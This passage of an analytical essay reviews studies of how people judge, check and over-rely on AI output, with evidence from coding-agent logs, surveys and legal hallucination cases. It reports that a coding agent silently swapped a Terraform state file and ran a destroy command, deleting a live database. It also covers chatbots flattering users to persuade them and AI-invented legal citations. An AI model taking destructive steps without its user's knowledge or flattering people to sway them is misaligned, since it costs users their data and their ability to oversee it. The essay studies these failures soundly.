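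### What makes an answer convincing

If users get no feedback, they have to judge an answer by how it reads. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people do this. They showed participants questions from an academic knowledge test and a trivia collection, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Participants didn't see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probability the model assigned to its answer.

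People overestimated the models' accuracy, and were worse than the models' own confidence scores at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers call these the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

The overestimate might be smaller in everyday use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, and anyone who assumed a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overestimated it. The models were also GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all much less capable than current ones. The effect of length is harder to attribute to the choice of questions, because the researchers compared explanations of different lengths on the same set of questions.

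*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined teams answering questions with AI help. An explanation that showed understanding of the question and coherent reasoning was a good sign that the AI's answer was correct, but people's trust followed surface features such as quotations.

Agreement from an AI also misled teams, which failed to adopt correct AI advice 64.5% of the time when an AI had confirmed their wrong answer. Teams that were better at the questions weren't necessarily better at using the AI. One strong team rejected too much of its advice, one weak team accepted too much, and teams of middling skill balanced the two best.

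### Why experience with one task is a poor guide to another

Even users who get feedback get it only on particular tasks, and have to guess how well the model will do on others. With a person, this is often easy, because someone who can interpret an insurance contract can almost certainly count the days since a policy began. A language model might interpret the contract correctly but miscount the days.

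*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) uses the term "human generalization function" for the rule people use to guess, from a model's answer to one question, how it will do on others. Its data show that people revise their expectations in predictable ways after seeing an answer, but models' actual strengths often don't follow the same pattern. As a result, when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the questions that people choose to give it.

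In an invented example, an insurer has 50 questions about contracts and 50 about dates. An old model gets 20% of the contract questions and 98% of the date questions right. A new one gets 90% and 80% right. The staff see the old model get contract questions wrong and use it only for dates, where it makes one error. They see the new model do well on contracts, assume that dates must be easy for it, and use it for all 100 questions. It makes 15 errors. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 10, the old model gains the insurer 39 points and the new one loses it 65, although the new model is far more accurate on average.

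The study measures how people generalise in aggregate, and individuals may differ. People might also get better at predicting models as they use them more. But improving the models can't solve the problem by itself, because better average performance misleads the staff in the example.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy as they moved between tasks. The 240 participants used what appeared to be one AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The researchers scripted its outputs to fix its accuracy on each task. They repeatedly asked participants how accurate they thought the system was and whether they would accept its output or act on their own.

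Users partly carried their estimates of the system's accuracy from one task to the next. Each extra 10 points in a user's estimate at the end of one task raised her starting estimate for the next by 3 to 4 points. A user who finished the grammar task expecting 90% accuracy would therefore start travel planning with an estimate about 9 to 12 points higher than a user who finished it expecting 60%.

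Biswas and colleagues describe a rational user as one who starts afresh with each new task, which seems too strict. If a system does badly at two tasks, it is reasonable to expect less of it at a third, because some systems are better than others. Whether people rely too much on earlier tasks depends on how closely accuracy on one task predicts accuracy on another, and for current models that varies.

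The second finding is clearer evidence of a mistake. Within a task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but at about half the rate required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. The researchers treat a person's initial belief as if it came from imagined past trials. Suppose a user expects 80% accuracy as firmly as if she had already seen 8 right answers out of 10. She then sees 10 real answers, 5 of them right. She should now expect 13 out of 20, or 65%. If she updated at half the proper rate, she would expect 72.5%.

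People who thought the system more accurate accepted its output more often. The paper is inconsistent about whether self-confidence also affected reliance. Its abstract reports that self-confident people relied on the system less than others who thought it equally accurate, but its introduction reports no such effect.

### Whether people mind unhumanlike mistakes

A model that fails at simple tasks and succeeds at difficult ones ought to be harder to predict, so users might trust it less than one that fails where a person would. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 American adults and real money at stake. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions and fail at one, three or five. Half the participants saw it fail at the simplest diagrams, and the other half saw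 it fail at the most complex.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, and those who used it earned $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. People do best under this rule by bidding what they think a try is worth.

Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People who saw the tool fail at easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average, against $0.25 for those who saw it fail at difficult ones, but the difference was not significant. Seeing it fail at easy diagrams did make people's survey answers about AI slightly less favourable.

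Participants also lowered their bids by too little as the tool made more errors. A user who expected the tool's record to continue, and who didn't mind taking small gambles, would have bid $0.45 after one error in ten, $0.35 after three and $0.25 after five. The actual bids were lower in every case, but the average fell by only $0.06 between one error and five, while the tool's value fell by $0.20. Bidding low could be partly reasonable, because participants had to write the instructions themselves and might have doubted their own ability. But that doubt doesn't explain why their bids fell so little.

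The result on easy and difficult tasks is limited because even an odd pattern of errors was easy to learn. All the errors fell at one end of the range, and participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool with unusual strengths and weaknesses as long as they can tell where it works. For example, a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for everything else, but people don't find it confusing. Language models' failures are harder to predict, and this experiment didn't test how people react when they can't find the pattern.

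### Which interventions improve discounting

Ground-truth feedback has the largest measured benefit. In Experiment 3 by Jones and colleagues, people followed the always-wrong adviser 21% of the time with feedback and 48% without it. Feedback also increased reliance on the adviser with a perfect record by 29 percentage points, so it didn't simply make people distrust advice. But in ordinary life, feedback on a chatbot's advice may arrive months later or never. Someone who follows a chatbot's career advice and doesn't get the job also can't tell whether the advice was to blame.

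Steyvers and colleagues rewrote models' explanations to open with wording that signalled low, medium or high confidence, and people adjusted their confidence accordingly. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence in the answers moved closer to the model's (a smaller calibration gap), and they came closer to the model in distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones (a smaller discrimination gap). Unlike a general warning, such wording differs from one answer to the next, so it can help people tell which answers to doubt.

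Wording that conveys a model's confidence can help only so much. If that confidence barely differs between right and wrong answers, even accurate wording will barely differ. This limit matters in practice because Rabanser and colleagues found that confidence only weakly separated right from wrong answers on general-assistant tasks. The wording also has to reflect the model's real confidence, because a chatbot that sounds hesitant as a matter of style would teach people to ignore its hesitation.

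Explaining a system's limitations in advance has had less effect. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Beforehand, groups received different introductions. The fullest one warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the result.

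This warning had some effect on how people judged individual assessments, but the effect was inconsistent. It had no effect on their overall trust in the system once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. On average, the introductions explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in the assessments and the system's actual performance. People's calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases. This fits with the results of Jones and colleagues, because people never found out which assessments were correct.

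Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered much more than what they had read, because the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance. Much of that effect could be due to some sets containing more wrong assessments than others. Even if everyone had reported the same trust, the gap would still have differed between sets. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself, so people apparently noticed the difference in quality a little.

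Another common proposal is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring people to commit to their own judgment first reduced overreliance and could improve the joint performance of person and machine. But everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had answered first, and up to 90% of them then abandoned their answer without any feedback. Those experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice straight away, so they don't show that answering first is useless. It presumably helps most when a person knows enough to give a good first answer.

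### Interventions that change how often people rely on AI, but not when

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from a model that was right 75% of the time, through interfaces that gave different amounts of information about the basis for the advice. The more detailed interfaces changed how often people followed the advice, but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

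Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. They were slightly able to tell the two apart, rejecting about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. But correct advice was three times as common, so their overrides did more harm than good. Even if they got the right answer every time they rejected wrong advice, they would have been right in about 64% of cases, compared with 75% if they had always followed the advice.

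Letting users correct a system's mistakes can lower their trust in it, whether or not the lower trust is warranted. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) ran three experiments on this, reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. "Feedback" in the title means corrections that users give to the system. In the first experiment, participants checked a system that drew boxes around objects in pictures. Those who redrew faulty boxes trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its results as right or wrong.

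When there was an objectively correct answer, correcting the system lowered people's trust in it, even if its accuracy improved as a result. Whether people believed the system was learning from them made no significant difference. The corrections may have made the mistakes more memorable. All participants in the first experiment also thought the system was getting worse over time, although its accuracy was constant.

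The effect disappeared when the correction was a matter of opinion, such as which words best indicated the topic of a paragraph. On that task, people thought the system was improving over time, though it wasn't. Users in both settings perceived a trend that didn't exist, which suggests they may have trouble noticing a real change after a silent update.

### Whether people check, and whether a warm manner stops them

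In most of these experiments, people could not look anything up. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants were given six difficult factual questions with a chatbot's answer to each, and could use the web freely. One question was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The chatbot was wrong half the time. A browser extension recorded which sites participants visited, with their consent.

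Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 on none. Those with more trust in chatbots checked less. Participants were slightly more likely to search the web if they thought a question was difficult for the chatbot, but they were no more likely to check its wrong answers than its right ones. So they apparently couldn't tell which answers most needed checking.

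Checking other sources didn't reliably help either. Visiting ordinary websites had no measurable effect on accuracy, while consulting another AI source was associated with slightly better answers. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, which probably made web searches less useful than usual. They also cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues on medical questions, in which people who searched the web as well as using an AI agreed with it less blindly and were more accurate as a result. The AI users were still less accurate overall than people without AI.

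The share of people who never check could well be higher in ordinary life. Participants knew the extension was recording them and had a search button beside every question. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. That is a sensible way to remove people who weren't trying, but it might also have removed the most trusting users.

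Half the participants used a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language. The other half used a neutral one that gave the same facts. The warm manner roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. It seems to have changed what people believed, since it had no significant effect on whether they checked.

Yazan and colleagues present warmth as a cause of overreliance, but the warm chatbot increased agreement with correct answers by nearly as much as with wrong ones. The effect on correct answers narrowly missed statistical significance, as did the effect on all answers combined. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree in general. That would still do harm when the answer is wrong, but these results aren't evidence that warmth makes people worse at spotting errors.

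Flattery may be more effective than friendliness. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues collected, the odds that an AI adviser changed a participant's mind were about two and a half times as high when its first message flattered the participant as when it didn't. No other tactic in the opening message predicted success. The researchers didn't control which conversations included flattery, so flattery might not be what changed people's minds. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40%.

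### Which results conflict

Experiment 4 by Jones and colleagues reproduces both of the older findings. On the first question, before the adviser had any record, people who disagreed with it changed their minds much more often when it was an AI than when it was human. But the AI also lost more influence when it made mistakes. Among people whose adviser was right half the time, the share who switched fell from 74% on the first question to 55% on the last for the AI, and from about 50% to 45% for humans. Even on the last question, people followed the AI more often than they followed a person.

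A larger conflict is that people relied too much on AI in some experiments and too little in others. The form of the advice probably explains much of this difference. The adviser that persuaded people to abandon correct answers they were confident in could hold a conversation. When the same adviser gave only a one-line hint, without feedback, 19% of participants switched to its answer if it had always been right and 16% if it had always been wrong. The people who bid too little for the diagram tool also saw only finished output, with no argument for it. But they had money at stake, unlike the students in the billiard-ball experiment, and no experiment here separates the effect of money from that of the form of the advice.

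Results also differ on whether people can learn an adviser's quality without being told. Jones and colleagues found that they couldn't, but two older studies of human advice found that they could. In one, advisers guessed the dates of historical events, and some wrong guesses were obvious, such as 1450 for the signing of the American constitution. Wrong answers to two-choice questions are harder to recognize. In the other, people learned to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works if the people themselves are usually right. Jones and colleagues had removed this clue by choosing questions that each participant got wrong half the time. Ordinary chatbot users know some of the answers, so they may learn a little more than the students in that experiment did.

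It is harder to explain why wording that conveyed uncertainty improved discrimination when richer interfaces did not, since both gave people information about individual answers. The wording may have helped because it came directly from a number that tracked correctness, while the interfaces left people to work out what the details meant. The experiments are also harder to compare because they measured different things. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they examined scepticism, checking or reliance, and several examined only reliance. A warning could make people sceptical without leading them to check anything.

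Most of the experiments also used systems that were wrong far more often than a good chatbot is on ordinary questions. At least one answer in ten was wrong in the diagram study, one in four in the study of interfaces, and half in the study of checking. Raees and Papangelis point out that people who comply with a very accurate system will perform well even though they aren't judging its advice. If the insurer's chatbot gets one question in fifty wrong, a customer who asks five questions and learns the truth each time has about a 90% chance of seeing no errors, in which case the feedback would lead her to trust it more.

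## What users do at work and at home

Outside experiments, people choose their own questions, can look things up, and often suffer the consequences of their mistakes. This could make them more careful with AI than experiment participants are, but they may also be less careful because nobody asks them to think hard about each answer. The evidence comes from surveys, in which people report their own behavior, and from court decisions and coding tool logs, which record some of what people actually do.

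### What people say about checking

Two large surveys from 2025 suggest that many people use AI output without checking it. A global study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and over half said relying on it too much had led to mistakes at work. EY, another accounting firm, found that fewer than a third of users regularly checked it, and only 27% did in Germany. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites these figures as background to a smaller study that gives a better idea of people's reasons.

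A survey in December 2024 and early January 2025 covered 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and used ChatGPT as its example. Five had never used such a model. Of the rest, 38% said they always verified its information, 51% checked selectively and 11% never checked.

The two results may agree, although the German-speaking users sound much more careful than the employees KPMG surveyed. Among the German-speaking users, 62% use an unchecked answer at least sometimes, counting both those who check selectively and those who never check. KPMG's 66% is consistent with that if it includes anyone who has ever used an unchecked answer. If it covers only people who usually don't check, the German-speaking users were far more careful, or said they were.

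Of the users, 68% had noticed a hallucination. When Ryser and colleagues asked how hallucinations affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss. The researchers conclude that people respond to hallucinations by adjusting their trust to the task rather than with blanket mistrust. The users who reported no change aren't necessarily complacent, because someone who already expected errors learns little from seeing one.

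One participant described checking answers more when an error would do more damage, when the participant knew too little to judge the answer, and when the answer seemed illogical. This is close to the rule that a check is worthwhile when the probability of an error times the loss it would cause exceeds the effort of checking (p × L > C). More damage means a larger L, and an illogical answer has a higher p. But a false answer that is fluent doesn't seem illogical, so this user would tend to miss it when the stakes were low or moderate. Among people who had noticed hallucinations, 58% said they had recognized them by their poor quality.

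A quarter of the participants said they decide how much to check based on the consequences, and 11% said they adjust their trust in the same way. Most questions were open-ended, so others may do the same but not have mentioned it. The study is good evidence that some users are cautious in this way, but weaker evidence that such caution is typical.

### What self-report can and cannot show

People can't report errors they never noticed. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 14% of users were unsure whether they had encountered a hallucination, and the 18% who said they hadn't may have missed them. Someone who catches one error in ten might sincerely claim to catch most of them.

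Answering a survey can also change people's opinions. The researchers showed participants an example of a hallucination, and at least two seem to have lost trust when they saw it. One of them had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and wondered whether to stop using it. Their answers reflect their reaction to the example rather than how carefully they had used ChatGPT before.

Some participants said that they always verified ChatGPT's output but also that they accepted its summaries uncritically. They may not think of a summary as information that needs verifying. Checking one properly also means reading the original, which the summary was supposed to save them from doing.

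Ryser and colleagues recruited volunteers through their university, LinkedIn and emails. The people most likely to answer eleven open questions about ChatGPT may also be the most thoughtful about using it. The researchers consider their results representative of people from similar cultural backgrounds because the sample was large and varied for a qualitative study, but a larger sample would not correct for this kind of self-selection.

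People can be wrong about how AI affects their own work. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR later had difficulty repeating the trial because many developers didn't want to do tasks without AI, though it thought newer tools probably did save time. The programmers' mistake is still a reason for caution about surveys, because people who misjudge how long they took on work they have just done could also misjudge how often they check AI's output.

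### How supervision of coding agents changes with experience

Coding agents provide better evidence because the software logs each time a user approves an action or interrupts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could let Claude Code run without approval and interrupt it at any time.

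| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action automatically | About 20% of sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupt Claude Code while it works | 5% of turns | About 9% of turns |

A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next. In the first row, newer users had completed fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users about 750. In the second row, newer users had completed about ten sessions.

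Anthropic argues that experienced users both approve more actions and interrupt more often because they supervise differently, though the first can look like complacency and the second like vigilance. A beginner who approves actions one at a time has little reason to interrupt, because she can refuse the next request. An experienced user lets the agent work, watches what it does, and steps in when it goes wrong.

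Checking only the actions an agent is likely to get wrong can be a better way to discount for its failures than approving every step. A user who knows that her agent handles routine edits well but tends to misunderstand database changes gains little by approving every edit, and can save her attention for the database changes. Someone who approves every step may look more careful but may be spreading the same attention across a hundred harmless actions and one dangerous one.

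The figures don't prove that experienced users do this, because interruptions might rise simply because more sessions run automatically. Suppose the share of automatic sessions rose from 20% to 40% while users' habits within each kind of session stayed the same. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns in manual sessions and 21% in automatic ones, assuming the sessions were about equally long. Such a large difference would be surprising, but Anthropic doesn't report the two rates separately.

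Heavy users may also have been different from the start. The analysis includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Many were probably professional programmers who would have supervised an agent differently from casual users even in their first week.

Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In a sample of 500,000 that Claude itself classified, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder interprets the same data less favorably than Anthropic does, noting that experienced users give the agent much more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

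Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the agent needed less correction, intervening as often as before would have wasted their time. The interruption rate alone therefore can't distinguish careful users from careless ones.

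*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions by outside researchers, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to it. They also pushed back against its response after about 46% of prompts. Even people who left all the code to the agent frequently objected to what it produced. But pushback presumably includes objections to a button's colour as well as to a deleted file, so the 46% doesn't measure how well people catch dangerous mistakes.

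Anthropic found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. But in *SWE-chat*, the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Users may therefore be wrong to rely on the agent to ask whenever it is unsure.

Watching an agent helps only if the user can stop a harmful action in time or undo it afterwards. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million. In the same sample, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones.

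### How well people check each action

Requiring users to approve every action would be safer if they read what they approved. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This is weak evidence of carelessness, since most requests are for safe, routine commands. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests.

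The same article describes a more informative experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a routine permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

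The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose. A programmer whose company's database is at risk might read more closely. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing users' approvals with an automated check, which is now the default for many customers. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes were just as low at the beginning. People seem to stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless.

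If they do, they may lose little by giving up the requests. Suppose an agent asks for 200 approvals in an afternoon and each takes five seconds to read, for a total of about 17 minutes. Suppose also that one afternoon in fifty includes a dangerous command whose damage would take 16 hours to repair, so the expected loss is about 19 minutes per afternoon. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands saves less than three of those minutes, while one who catches 95% saves about 18, barely more than the 17 spent reading.

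A command that destroys something irreplaceable would justify much more effort in checking, but a reviewer who misses six in seven dangerous commands is a poor defence. Restricting what the agent can access is a better defence, but many users have loosened those restrictions. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents before starting work. A plan is easier to understand than a string of commands, and a mistake in it can spoil everything that follows, so reading it is a good use of limited attention. Some people who reject a plan have presumably found an error, while others just want something different. But the gap between 39% and 3% is good evidence that the same people who click through individual actions still examine decisions they think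 are important.

### How Alexey Grigorev lost a database

Letting an agent run and watching for trouble can also fail badly. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering. In February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live database of the community's course platform, which held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. The agent at PocketOS had acted without its user's knowledge, but Grigorev had several chances to stop his, which he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

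He was moving another website to Amazon's cloud service with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from written descriptions. Claude advised him to keep this site separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. As a result, a mistake with one could damage the other.

Terraform keeps a state file listing what it has already built. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of any existing resources and began to build everything again. He noticed an implausibly long list of new resources, stopped the agent and asked why. Up to this point, he had supervised the agent much as Anthropic says experienced users do.

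Grigorev then told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, and fetched the old state file for comparison. He didn't notice that the agent had replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The agent said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one at a time. He thought this was logical and let it continue. The command deleted the whole platform, including the automatic backups he had been counting on.

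Amazon found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours later. Until then he had to consider that the data might be gone for good. He also had to buy a more expensive support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud costs.

In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says that he teaches Terraform and knew the project so well that making changes felt natural. His expertise helped him recognise the long list as a mistake. But because he knew a good reason to use the "destroy" command and didn't know that the state file had changed, he may also have accepted it more easily than a novice, who might have been frightened by the word.

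He blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reviews each plan and carries out any deletion himself, keeps separate backups, and runs a nightly test that restores one of them. He adopted these measures only after the loss, although each would have been a small burden compared with losing the data.

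### Why lawyers keep filing invented citations

In April 2025, the legal scholar Damien Charlotin began collecting court decisions about content that AI had made up. He had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that his database generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out mistakes that nobody caught and invented cases that lawyers found before filing.

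The database therefore can't show what share of lawyers check their citations. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to lawyers, compares about 955 documented American cases with some 40 million lawsuits filed in the United States since the start of 2023, or one in about 41,000. Many of those lawsuits presumably involved no AI, so this rate greatly understates how often someone who uses AI for legal research files a falsehood.

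The quarterly number of cases seems to have peaked. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. If he is right, lawyers are encountering fewer invented cases, and the decline doesn't show that they have become better at discounting for them.

Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. At the end of 2025 the database had an estimated 712 cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Adding the 1,390 from 2026 gives 2,102, about 230 short of the current total, so he has apparently added many older cases since. Another 86 late additions to the third quarter would bring it level with the first.

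The errors may also be getting harder to find. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court that observed in February that the errors are now often false quotations or misstatements of the law. An opponent can quickly search for a case to find out that it doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to find out that it says something else. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 errors in American cases, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations.

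The first well-known case of lawyers filing citations invented by AI made headlines around the world in 2023. Willison (2025) recalls in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he hoped the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. In October 2026, Ott (2026) wrote in *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* that every lawyer knew the story. Some lawyers evidently knew that AI invents cases and still filed them, because they did it again after a judge had caught them.

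In a trademark dispute in New York, a lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases didn't exist. When the court demanded an explanation, he responded with a document containing another false citation. After the court warned him, he submitted a third filing with another invented case. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that he had put the original brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. He may have believed that the AI review verified them, but a model that can invent a case can also approve an invented one. Looking up each citation in a legal database would have shown whether the case existed.

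The judge entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. In October 2026, by contrast, another New York judge imposed no penalty after finding that a lawyer had broken the rules by citing a case that AI had invented. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) explains that sanctions for such violations are discretionary and must go no further than necessary to deter a repetition. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which most of the judges only reminded the lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions.

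It is hard to say how much uneven penalties weaken deterrence. The cases multiplied in 2025, but more lawyers were presumably starting to use AI, and there might have been many more cases without any sanctions. The worst offenders may also be unusually hard to deter. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes another New York case in which invented citations kept appearing, even in the brief opposing sanctions. The lawyer admitted that he hadn't prepared, reviewed or filed at least one of his client's motions.

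Overwork probably explains more of the ordinary cases. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Of the firms responsible, 90% were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Such firms often have too much work and little support, so they have a strong reason to use AI and little time to check its output. But small firms also make up most of the American legal profession, so the 90% figure alone doesn't show that their lawyers are more careless.

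Some of these lawyers thought they had chosen a safe tool. Of the 34 cases that identified the tool, about half involved ChatGPT, but several involved products designed for legal research. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such products. A lawyer who distrusts ChatGPT but trusts a specialist service is adjusting to each tool's reputation and may still check far too little.

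Professional sanctions also don't apply to many of the people involved. About 60% of the American cases in the analysis Legal Reader describes involved people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose and may never have heard of the problem. In the entries Charlotin recorded for late April and early May 2026, courts often gave these litigants only a warning.

Judges make the same mistake. In October 2026, a federal appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose order had cited a nonexistent decision and attributed statements to fictitious people. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a law clerk had used AI to draft the order. Judges have clerks to check their work and can look up any case they cite, so a lack of legal knowledge or access to sources can't explain the error.

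### Who discounts best

Experts are better able to recognise errors, but they don't reliably look for them. Every lawyer in Charlotin's database could have looked up a citation, and Grigorev understood the command that deleted his own database. But in Ryser and colleagues' survey, the users who never checked mostly seemed to lack knowledge of the subject or the technology. One had assumed that ChatGPT was reputable. Expertise seems to help most when something prompts the expert to use it, as the long list of resources did for Grigorev.

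There is better evidence that frequent users discount for failures. They shift from approving each action to watching and interrupting, as one would expect of people who have learned where an agent tends to fail. But Anthropic doesn't report whether experienced users lose less data or accept fewer mistakes, which would test this directly. Repetition can also dull attention, as it did for the testers who had already answered 50 requests.

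People say they check more when they have more to lose. Users in the German-speaking survey said they were more careful with university essays and professional work than with trivial questions. Yet the New York lawyer was already facing sanctions when he filed his third set of false citations, and Grigorev risked his own platform to save a few dollars a month. Both presumably thought an error so unlikely that the size of the possible loss had little effect on what they did.

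No study compares these groups on the same task. The people who discount best are probably those who will bear the loss and quickly find out whether the model was right. Programmers often find out quickly, because faulty code tends to crash when they run it. A lawyer may not learn that a citation is wrong for months, and then only if an opponent or a judge looks up the case. The person with the most to lose may not be able to check at all. For example, the New York lawyer's client, a company, lost the lawsuit because of citations that it had hired him to get right.

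## How much harm would remain if users did discount

Operational failures would matter less than their number suggests if users prevented most of the harm by relying on a model less, or checking it more, where they expect it to fail. The evidence that users adjust in this way is mixed. Even if they do, we still need to know how much harm their caution prevents.

Discounting would probably remove most of the harm from many everyday failures, so an error rate is a poor measure of harm. A programmer who runs every function a model writes loses a few minutes when one crashes. The EBU found a significant issue in 45% of news answers, but those answers would do little damage if readers treated each one as a lead to check and opened its source articles.

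The argument is much weaker against records of past harm. Charlotin's 2,334 court cases are mostly failures that nobody caught in time, so reducing that number because lawyers know about hallucination would count their caution twice.

### What caution costs

Checking also has a cost, even when it catches every error. In the earlier example of 100 answers, a user who checked everything spent 400 to avoid ten errors that would have cost her 500, and no incident database would record the 400 she spent.

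A user who can't tell which answers are doubtful either accepts the expected loss on each answer, p × L, or pays C for a check. If checking is worthwhile, it removes this share of her loss:

1 − C/(p × L)

Checking saves more than half of the expected loss only when it costs less than half of that loss. If the error rate is 10% and a check costs 4, checking saves 20% of the expected loss when a wrong answer costs 50, and 96% when it costs 1,000. So the argument is strongest for important output that is easy to check, such as a legal citation. It is weak for a summary of a long report, because checking the summary means reading the report.

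Users also lose the value of correct output that they reject or never ask for. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a widget that costs $10 to make and causes $1 of harm on average. If consumers believe the harm is $1.50, they treat the price as $11.50. Someone who values the widget at $11.25 then doesn't buy it and misses a gain of 25 cents.

Failures still harm a user who catches them, because she has to check for them. Discounting can only reduce her losses, since a user who knows the error rate won't lose more to checking than she would to the errors. But if the model's error rate fell to 1%, she could stop checking and would lose 50 instead of 400. The other 350 is a loss she bears because the model is less reliable than that.

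### Losses to people who never chose the system

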